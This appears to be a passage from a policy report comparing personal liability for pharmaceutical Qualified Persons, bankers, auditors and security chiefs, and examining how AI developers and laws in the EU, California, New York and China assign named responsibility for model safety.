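The MHRA selects companies by risk, so these percentages can't be read as the share of all companies with serious problems. In 2021/22, 14 of the 32 inspections followed a tip-off, other intelligence or an earlier critical finding. Four of those 14 (29 per cent) produced a critical finding, compared with two of the 18 routine inspections (11 per cent). Even the routine inspections examined the systems and products that the MHRA considered riskiest. A critical finding doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, because the grade also covers potential risks to public health and serious breaches of the law.

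The EU's figures look better, at least for the companies that EMA's committee chose to inspect. EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) counts 59 inspections of companies with centrally authorised human medicines. National programmes accounted for 49 of them, and EMA breaks down the findings only for the ten that its committee requested. Those ten produced 87 findings, of which 29 were major and none critical. The most common problems were in handling reports of adverse reactions. In the five inspections that EMA's veterinary committee requested, the QPPV was one of the three most common areas for findings. This hints that inspectors do find fault with the role when they count such findings, but five inspections are too few to show much, and veterinary medicines fall under different rules.

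### Factories and the QP's paperwork

GMP inspections show more of what a QP relies on. In MHRA's *GMP Inspection Deficiencies 2013*, the most common serious problem was how factories investigated things that had gone wrong, as it had been in each of the previous four years. Some investigations had been open for more than a year. In one case, inspectors found no evidence that the QP had been involved in investigating repeated complaints about unfit tablets.

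Supplier audits were another frequent weakness. One report was so general that inspectors could not tell what the auditor had looked at. One company still had a supplier on its approved list four months after an audit concluded that the supplier should be removed, and had accepted deliveries in the meantime. Failures like these make the certificate less reliable even when the QP has followed every step of Annex 16.

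The 2019 figures in the table come from *Part I* (2021), an analysis by the data company Redica Systems. Its count of 137 critical deficiencies is not comparable with the 29 that the MHRA reported for 2013, because Redica Systems counted every line of the MHRA's spreadsheet as a separate deficiency, including lines that may have been parts of a larger one. Inspectors cited Annex 16, but they gave critical grades mostly to deficiencies in quality systems and the manufacture of sterile medicines. This could mean that QPs mostly certify batches properly, or that when a batch is badly made, inspectors record the fault under manufacture and don't record a second one for the QP's certification.

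EMA's *Chapter 2* reports the results of GMP inspections by European authorities in 2025. The authorities issued 2,436 certificates of compliance and 17 statements of non-compliance, which bar a site's medicines from the EU market. Non-compliance was rarer at sites in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (7 of 2,010) than elsewhere (10 of 443). This comparison does not show whether QPs account for any of the difference. Factories elsewhere have no QP of their own under EU law, but they also differ in their products, staff and local regulators, and European inspectors visit them for particular reasons.

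EMA also confirmed 167 quality defects in centrally authorised medicines in 2025, and companies recalled batches of 11 such medicines. None of the defects was in the most dangerous class. The causes included failed laboratory tests, contamination and packaging mix-ups. A QP had certified the recalled batches, but a recall doesn't always mean the QP made a mistake, because a tablet can meet its specification on the day of certification and fail it a year later.

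### Refused batches and early warnings

If a QP refuses a batch because a steriliser was too cool, the batch stays in quarantine, the company destroys it and nobody outside hears about it. Outsiders also don't hear about it when a QPPV persuades a chief executive to add a warning before the regulator asks. The successes that would best support the roles are therefore largely missing from the record, whereas failures are reported in press releases.

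This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from recalls. Suppose 11 unsafe batches get past QPs in a year and are recalled. The QPs might have stopped one unsafe batch out of 12, or 1,089 out of 1,100 (99 per cent), and an outsider would see 11 recalls either way. Companies need not report refusals, so no regulator routinely collects data on how many unsafe batches QPs stop.

Regulators can be slow to publish even the data their inspectors collect. The newest figures on the MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice inspection deficiencies* page are for 2019. The MHRA refused a request for the 2020 to 2022 figures in *FOI 23/235* (2023), saying it would publish them shortly. The reply gave the expected publication date as "x date", apparently a template placeholder that had not been filled in.

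Regulators sometimes release inspection reports on individual companies on request. In *FOI 24/115 Freedom of information request* (2024), the MHRA released six redacted pharmacovigilance inspection reports, including ones on Dr Reddy's and Glenmark. A researcher could use such reports to check how often inspectors criticise the QPPV's access, authority or workload. Measuring what the QP's veto achieves would require different data, such as a sample of refused batches from several companies, with the reason for each refusal and what the company did next.

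## Surveys and studies of whether personal liability changes conduct

Recalls and inspections reveal little about the problems QPs prevent, so we can't use them to determine whether the threat of a personal penalty makes anyone more careful. Surveys of people in these roles and comparisons with countries and professions that have different rules might help.

### Why a personal penalty might work, or backfire

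Legal scholars call someone a gatekeeper if they can prevent a wrong by withholding their cooperation. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman explained when it makes sense to penalise such a person as well as the wrongdoer. A company that expects to earn €2 million from a doubtful batch may give up the sale only if it fears a very large fine. Its QP earns the same salary whether or not the batch goes out, so a much smaller penalty could make them refuse to certify it. The company can't lawfully sell the batch without a QP's certificate, so that refusal can stop the sale.

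Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability would work only if wrongdoers can't easily find a more obliging gatekeeper, and if gatekeepers can detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost. QPs meet these conditions only in part. A company with two QPs can ask the other if one refuses to certify a batch, and the QPs who certified contaminated valsartan had no practical way to find the impurity. The theory fits QPPVs less well, because they have no certificate to withhold. A penalty might make a QPPV warn the regulator sooner, but the company could go on selling the medicine.

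Personal liability can also backfire. If the employer promises to cover the QP's fines and legal costs, the penalty falls on shareholders again. If nobody covers them, the QP may refuse batches over trivial doubts, and patients may go without medicine that was almost certainly fine. Experienced people may turn the job down, leaving it to candidates who have fewer alternatives and are easier to pressure. A prosecutor may charge only the QP who signed, even if a director's budget cut caused the problem.

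When a conviction requires knowledge, liability also gives people a reason not to find out about problems. In the earlier example, the British QP was probably safe from prosecution because they never opened the laboratory report.

### An invented example: to sign or to refuse

Suppose a batch has passed its tests, but nobody has finished investigating a fault in the factory. The QP thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the batch is unsafe. If the QP signs and it is unsafe, there is a 10 per cent chance that an authority will find out and take action, which would cost the QP €400,000 in lost earnings and legal fees. The expected cost of signing is 0.05 × 0.10 × €400,000 = €2,000. If the QP refuses, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the job, which would cost €60,000 before they found another. The expected cost of refusing is 0.10 × €60,000 = €6,000, so a QP who cared only about money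 would sign.

This QP would refuse only if the chance of an unsafe batch were above 15 per cent, which is much too high for patients. If an unsafe batch would do €20 million of harm and destroying it would cost €500,000, the company should destroy any batch with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of signing at 5% risk | Expected cost of refusing | QP refuses if the risk is above |
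|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €2,000 | €6,000 | 15% |
| The employer covers half the QP's loss from a sanction | €1,000 | €6,000 | 30% |
| Authorities act against the QP in 60% of unsafe batches | €12,000 | €6,000 | 2.5% |
| The chance of dismissal falls to 1 in 60 | €2,000 | €1,000 | 2.5% |
| 60% enforcement and a 1-in-60 chance of dismissal together | €12,000 | €1,000 | 0.4% |

In this example, protecting the QP against dismissal has the same effect as a sixfold increase in enforcement, and it is probably cheaper. Doing both would make the QP too cautious. They would refuse a batch with a 1 per cent risk, so the company would destroy €500,000 of medicine to avoid an expected €200,000 of harm.

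The figures are made up, and real QPs also have a conscience. But the example shows why a harsh maximum sentence can have little effect on its own if authorities rarely impose it and employers can easily punish a refusal.

### Surveys of QPs and QPPVs

Few surveys of European QPs have been published, and the main ones come from their professional association, the European QP Association. The association can reach QPs more easily than an outside researcher could, but its members may be better informed than other QPs, and it has an interest in how the profession looks. None of the results below covers workload or how often managers press QPs to release a batch.

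*European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* reports 413 answers from almost 1,800 members surveyed, a response rate of about 23 per cent. The survey asked about batches from supply chains in which inspectors had declared one of the sites non-compliant with GMP. To avoid a shortage, 44 per cent of respondents would be prepared to certify such a batch. The share rose to 60 per cent for critical medicines, roughly meaning those with no appropriate alternative whose absence could seriously harm patients. More than 90 per cent thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

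The law doesn't seem to have frightened these respondents into refusing everything. But contacting the authorities also gives a QP someone to share the blame with, so the answers could reflect concern for patients, fear of liability or both. The question was also hypothetical, and more than three-quarters of the members did not answer.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the association surveyed QPs about remote certification, in which they sign for a batch without being at the manufacturer's site. More than 300 answered in March 2021. Ulrich Kissel, the association's chair, reported the results in *Survey of QPs on Remote Certification* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2021). One in five respondents was satisfied with limited data and documents, down from 30 per cent a year earlier. Only 58 per cent had access to summaries of the evidence that the manufacturing process worked reliably. Between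 16 and 20 per cent of the procedures for exchanging documents relied mainly or fully on email, which Kissel did not consider robust enough.

A fifth of these QPs also believed that remote certification was not legally defensible, almost a year after the Commission, EMA and national authorities had announced that member states would accept it. A penalty can't guide someone who is wrong about what the law allows, and at most will make them cautious in general. In this case, it could have led QPs to go to the factory during a pandemic when the law didn't require it.

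The association has also surveyed QPs about liability and insurance, according to *Current Activities of the EQPA*, a notice from around the end of 2018 that gives no figures. The European GMP-Auditor Association's *GMP Audit Survey Report* (2026) covers legal liability and whistleblowing among auditors, whose reports QPs rely on. The survey had no space for free comments, so auditors could not describe their experiences.

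There is even less evidence about QPPVs. In March 2023 the Dutch inspectorate (IGJ) sent a questionnaire to the QPPV of every company with a marketing authorisation in the Netherlands. According to IGJ's *Risk assessment questionnaire*, inspectors score the answers and give priority for inspection to the companies with the highest risk. A QPPV who admits to being overworked makes an inspection more likely, so the answers may not be candid. *Current career situations of Chinese pharmacovigilance professionals working for pharmaceutical companies* used a 17-item scale to measure mental pressure among 127 people, but they were safety staff in general and did not hold the QPPV's legal position.

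### What Chinese QPs would reject

The most detailed research on the QP's decision comes from China, which introduced a similar role in 2011. The Chinese counterpart, here called the authorised person, must be a full-time employee, and no batch can go on sale without their approval.

In *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions*, Ren, Wang and Sun (2020) gave authorised persons two hypothetical cases. In both, the medicine had passed its tests but the factory had broken the rules. In the serious case, workers had departed from the registered process at a key mixing step, and someone had fabricated the batch record. In the minor case, the factory had used a new machine without first showing that it worked properly.

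The researchers recruited through professional groups online, and 204 of the 227 people who took part gave valid answers. Ren and colleagues call this a response rate of 90 per cent, but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and did not respond. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to reject the batch was 6.11 in the serious case and 5.62 in the minor one. The serious case involved a forged record, so an average of 6.11 is somewhat worrying, especially since people tend to describe themselves as stricter than they are.

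People who identified strongly with their profession were more inclined to reject the batches, and so were those who felt attached to their employer. Ren and colleagues suggest that loyal employees protect the company by keeping it within the law. Another possible explanation is that some people gave the more flattering answer to every question. The results suggest that professional identity matters, but the researchers did not vary the penalty for signing, so the study does not show whether liability affects the decision.

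China's requirement for an authorised person, in force for seven years by 2018, did not prevent one of the country's worst medicine scandals. That year it emerged that Changchun Changsheng, a maker of rabies vaccine, had used expired stock, changed batch numbers and production dates, and falsified its records.

*Characteristics, risk management and GMP standards of pharmaceutical companies in China* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses the GMP inspection results of 294 of the 380 medicine makers in Anhui province, from 2017 to 2019. Forty-five companies (15 per cent) failed. Companies whose authorised person had worked there longer tended to do better, but the difference was small. Ten more years at the company was associated with a result 0.13 points better on a scale from 1 (minor defects) to 3 (failure), and the estimate was of borderline statistical significance.

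Chen and colleagues read this as support for the authorised person system, but it is just as likely that well-run companies keep their staff longer. Companies whose authorised person had a bachelor's degree also did worse than those whose authorised person had less education, which is hard to explain unless other differences between the companies, perhaps including ownership, affected the results. None of the 15 foreign-owned companies failed, compared with 3 of 14 state-owned ones and 42 of 265 private ones. Since the law required all these companies to have an authorised person, the study can't show what happens without one.

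### The American way: a company unit and liable executives

American law does not require a manufacturer to name a QP to the government. It requires a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch. Personal liability depends on a person's position in the company. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive if the company ships an adulterated or misbranded medicine and the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the executive knew about the violation or intended it. A first offence carries up to a year in prison. A medicine counts as adulterated if its factory did not follow GMP, even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself.

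The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged other firms' medicines under its own label. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Court upheld his conviction five to four. It reasoned that the law could place the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

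In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the doctrine to John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, because rodents had got into food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated sanitation to subordinates he considered dependable. This is the leading case on liability without knowledge, although Park did know of the problem, because the Food and Drug Administration had sent him a letter about the warehouse. His fine was $250. Executives can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

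The doctrine's advantage over the QP's liability is that it reaches people who control budgets. A QP can refuse a batch from a badly maintained factory, but a chief executive can pay for the maintenance. However, American prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, and the convictions in its best-known use against a medicines company did not keep that company within the law. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misbranding the drug and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. None went to prison. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to felonies that covered conduct from 2007 to 2017.

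### India's proposal and the trouble with comparing countries

India may soon adopt a role similar to the QP's. On 3 November 2026 its health ministry proposed that manufacturers nominate a qualified and experienced person to release each batch, keep records of the release and issue a certificate in a set format. According to IANS's *Govt proposes mandatory batch-release authorisation for drug manufacturers* (2026), companies must already tell the authorities who is in charge of manufacturing and testing, but not who approves a batch for sale. IANS does not mention a new penalty for the person. The proposal was open for public comment, so the final rule may differ.

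If India adopted the rule and its medicines improved by 2030, the improvement would be hard to attribute to the new role because the ministry proposed other changes at the same time. Webindia123's *Instant freeze on substandard drugs* (2026) reported a plan to suspend manufacturing licences immediately after critical quality failures. Two weeks later the ministry proposed stronger rules on quality management and distribution, along with more flexibility under India's GMP rules for some types of medicine, according to IANS's *Govt proposes pharma distribution norms, eases revised Schedule M rules* (2026). A company might improve its factory because it fears losing its licence, with little thought about who signs.

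Comparing countries at a single point in time is also hard, because they differ in wealth, in the age of their factories and in how often inspectors visit. Ren and colleagues report 234 on-site inspections in China in 2018, for about 7,000 manufacturers. A country that tests more medicines also finds more bad ones, so thorough testing can make its market look worse. Countries also share suppliers. The contaminated valsartan reached patients both in the EU, where QPs had certified it, and in the United States, which has no QPs.

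India could make its own reform easier to evaluate by applying the rule to a random selection of manufacturers first and to the rest two years later. Inspectors could then compare similar factories with and without the named person, all under the same licence rules.

### Bankers and auditors

Studies of two other professions come close to such a test. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same state could have very different amounts at stake depending on when they had married.

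Banks run by men with protected family wealth borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich, which makes it more likely that liability itself was the cause. This is good evidence that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. It is less informative about QPs, because these bankers ran the business and could gain from the risks they took.

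An auditor's position is closer to a QP's, since an auditor certifies other people's work and is paid by the client. Britain has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name since 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings and auditors expressed reservations more often. Audit fees also rose. But the requirement came in during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

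In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit in a public filing since 2017. Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found no consistent improvement in audit quality. This may be because American partners don't sign the report, or because their firms already knew who was responsible and could discipline them. A company also knows who its QP is, so the QP's name on a certificate would mainly matter if someone outside the company acted on it.

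### Senior managers in British finance

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it hard to penalise the people who had run failed banks, because responsibility was spread over so many committees. The UK responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and was extended to most other financial firms in December 2019. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and a written statement sets out what each of them is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms also certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs, whereas a QP certifies products.

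The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, the firms were answering their own supervisor, and few banks would tell it that their managers' behaviour had not improved. The regime also applied to every bank from the same day, so there were no similar banks outside it for comparison.

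Fines on senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Abarca's case is the more useful comparison for a QP because he had not sufficiently checked a supplier's assurance that it was ready.

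A rarely used penalty can still change conduct. Managers may check more simply because a document lists them as responsible if a particular failure occurs. But then much of the effect may come from the written statement, which a company could adopt without making anyone personally liable.

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They opened consultations in July 2025. The first changes, set out in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) policy statement *PS26/6* (2026), mostly took effect on 24 April 2026 and ease rules on matters such as criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also covers a proposal to shorten the statutory deadline for deciding senior manager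 applications to two months. This will make little difference at the Prudential Regulation Authority, which already decides 98 per cent of applications within that time, according to the FCA (2026).

A second set of proposals, from October 2026, goes further. It would end formal certification for about 139,000 people, and the FCA expects it to save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)), or about £1,650 per person if all the savings came from certification. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the proposals as support for growth. Firms can measure what certification costs them, but nobody has a comparable figure for the misconduct it prevents, so the proposals don't show that certification was useless.

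Under the FCA's senior manager reforms, firms would notify the regulator of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that this could let in unsuitable people. EU medicines law already requires only notification for QPPVs.

The regime also covers AI that banks use. The regulators have not created a separate senior manager role for AI, so the people who answer for technology, risk or a line of business also answer for the models used there. In a 2024 survey of almost 120 financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84 per cent had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34 per cent said they completely understood the AI they used. Another 46 per cent had a partial understanding, largely because other companies had built the models. Making a manager answerable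 for such a model does not give them access to the supplier's test results. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to clarify by the end of the year who should answer for harm caused by AI.

### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

Computer security shows how people react when they suddenly become personally liable. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security when Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

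In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, the company's security chief, Tim Brown, faced no penalty, but he spent two years as a defendant. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, which thousands of customers then installed. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Brown and the company for misleading investors about its security. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

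Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach, and no court punished him for failing to keep the hackers out. A security chief who reports a breach honestly therefore has little to fear from the verdict, although the suit against Brown made this look less clear for a while.

The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries in early 2024, and 66 per cent were concerned about personal liability, up from 62 per cent a year earlier. Later that year, the security company BlackFog surveyed 400 security decision-makers in Britain and the United States, and 70 per cent said that stories of personal liability had made them think less of the role. About a third felt they could face consequences inside the company for reporting a failing and prosecution for not reporting it.

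Both companies sell security products and benefit from publicity about security chiefs' anxieties. People can also think less of a job without leaving it, and neither survey tracked who resigned or whether those who stayed reported breaches sooner. In Proofpoint's survey, 72 per cent would not join a company that did not offer them directors and officers insurance. This insurance may keep good candidates in the profession, but it also covers some of the costs that were supposed to make them careful.

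## Who answers for safety at AI developers today

AI developers have no standard post for the safety of their models comparable to the security chief, a job that most large companies have and that is much the same everywhere. No law in the EU or the United States requires a named person to certify a model before release. Developers have set up their own arrangements, which differ a good deal.

### Anthropic has a named officer

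Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes closest to having a QP. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, makes a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for putting it into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks whether there are enough resources to carry out the policy and receives reports of breaches. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in 2024. The appointment meant that the person checking the models also helped lead their development. EU medicines law allows a similar conflict of interest when a factory owner acts as their own QP.

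Anthropic's experts assess the dangers of its models in a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise before it goes to the chief executive and the officer. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If both have to approve, the officer has a veto like a QP's, but if the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer is only an adviser. The policy also doesn't specify who the officer reports to or on what grounds the company may remove them.

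The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can supervise the pair. The trust's financially independent trustees choose some of the directors. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described a process in which decisions went to both bodies before the company acted on them. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report first and inform both bodies promptly afterwards. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same danger anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a share sale, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

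A QP certifies each batch before sale, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that certain risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn how the company judged it, even if the officer approved that use at the start.

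Anthropic can also change the standard that the officer applies. The company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced this with narrower promises to delay, some of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and the version of 8 July was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). The chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whereas a medicines company that wants a looser limit for an impurity has to ask a public authority.

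No regulator has to approve or register the officer. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. It also promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. These promises make it easier to complain about the officer, but do little to protect an officer who tells the chief executive that a profitable model must be delayed.

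### OpenAI has a committee outside management

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a board committee provides the strongest check. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework covers models for release and important agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally.

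The Safety and Security Committee can intervene after that. In 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Management briefs the members on safety tests for major releases, and they can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. According to Fortune (2025), this power covers chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as systems that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

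OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation now controls the business, a public benefit corporation (a company that may seek profit but also has a stated mission). The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the agreements let the nonprofit's safety committee require safeguards "up to and including halting model releases". When the company makes safety decisions, it must consider only the mission.

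Kolter therefore reports to the nonprofit's board and not to the chief executive, Sam Altman, although Altman also sat on that board at the time of the restructuring. Most directors then served on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, but Kolter served only on the nonprofit's, with a right to observe the company's board meetings. California's attorney general reviewed the restructuring because the nonprofit is a charity, and the resulting memorandum of understanding names Kolter. Few other safety overseers at AI developers appear by name in an agreement with the state, though the memorandum does not license him to hold the role and nobody examined whether he was qualified for it.

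Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had used its power to delay releases. Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which deserves some weight because it comes from a critic. The delays became public only because of the lawsuit. Like a medicines company whose QP refuses a batch, OpenAI doesn't have to announce that its committee has delayed a model, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens or why.

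Kolter is more independent than most QPs because his career does not depend on OpenAI. But he also has another job, and the committee depends on management's briefings, whereas a QPPV has a broad right to see information and must be available at all hours. The committee is better placed to resist pressure over a release than to notice a problem that arises outside working hours.

### Google DeepMind relies on internal forums

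Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has no published equivalent of Kolter or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). The forum sits below an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

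Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets out how the company handles severe risks. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the framework requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, so that body can refuse a release. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Since September 2025 the company has also planned such reviews for some large-scale internal uses, chiefly where a model could greatly speed up AI research.

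The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. This criticism is fair as far as accountability goes. If a forum approves a dangerous model, an investigator would have to work out from its records who knew what. British regulators had the same difficulty with bank committees after 2008. A forum may still judge better than one person, since its members can correct each other.

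### EU law regulates the company

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Under Article 55 they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and secure their models. The provider is normally a company, and the Act doesn't require it to name, train or register a safety officer.

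Fines also fall on the company rather than on individuals. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, but the manager who approved the model would pay nothing under this article. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

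A developer from outside the EU must "by written mandate, appoint an authorised representative" in the Union. This representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This duty to speak up is stronger than any in the articles on the QP. However, the representative can be a company, including the developer's own EU subsidiary, which is unlikely to end its parent's mandate.

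The code of practice for general-purpose models covers how companies organise themselves in more detail. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" from their models at all levels of the organisation (safety commitment 8). According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the related measures are to assign and document who oversees, owns, monitors and checks these risks, and to give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

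The code also describes an arrangement that counts as meeting the commitment, in which a board committee or another independent body oversees risk. At least one executive supports and monitors the work, and this executive must not also run research or product development. A chief science officer could hardly fill that role, so a company with an arrangement like the one Anthropic made in 2024 would need another executive. Signatories send the AI Office a framework that describes how they have allocated responsibility. The office can therefore learn which job carries the responsibility, but the code doesn't require the person in that job to have a diploma or the office's approval.

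The AI Act comes closer to requiring qualified people at companies that use AI than at companies that develop it. Under Article 26, companies that deploy high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An employer may need a competent person to supervise its screening software, but the developer of the model inside it has no matching duty to name one.

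### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a computing threshold must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could satisfy that with a safety officer, a committee or a chain of approvals, without having to name anyone.

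According to Anthropic, which supported the law, companies' other main duties are to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, publish reports on new models before deploying them, and confidentially disclose summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty from the company of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

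SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be liable for a penalty. But the developer chooses which promises to include in that framework. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If a promise about the officer appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can break it without breaching its duty to follow the compliance framework. It would still break the law if it made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

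SB 53 gives specific protection to "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. If they show that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

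This is more explicit than anything in the EU's articles on the QP but, like the EU's Whistleblower Directive, it may not help a safety officer who merely withholds approval.

New York came close to requiring a responsible individual. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, under which a developer's safety protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Before the law took effect, the governor and legislators agreed to model it on California's, replacing that phrase with one about internal governance practices. The revised law will apply from 1 January 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and identify themselves and their main owners to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties, again paid by the company, will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the earlier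 wording didn't require qualifications or a personal penalty, but it would have given investigators someone to contact first.

### China registers some security officers

Chinese law more often requires companies to name a responsible individual, although mainly for network and data security. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that operate networks, including AI developers, to designate a person in charge of network security. Companies that handle "important data", whose loss could harm national security or public safety, must also appoint a data security officer.

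The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require that officer to have professional knowledge of data security and relevant management experience, and to belong to the company's management. The officer must also have the right to report directly to the authorities. These conditions resemble the QPPV's, and France's responsible pharmacist, like the officer, has a seat in management.

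China's clearest requirement to register a named person concerns personal data. Under Article 52 of the Personal Information Protection Law, companies that handle data on many people must appoint a protection officer and give the officer's name and contact details to the authorities. The threshold is one million people, which a popular chatbot can pass in days. In serious cases, regulators can fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan (roughly €120,000) and temporarily bar them from senior posts. Regulators must establish who was directly responsible, so the officer isn't automatically liable.

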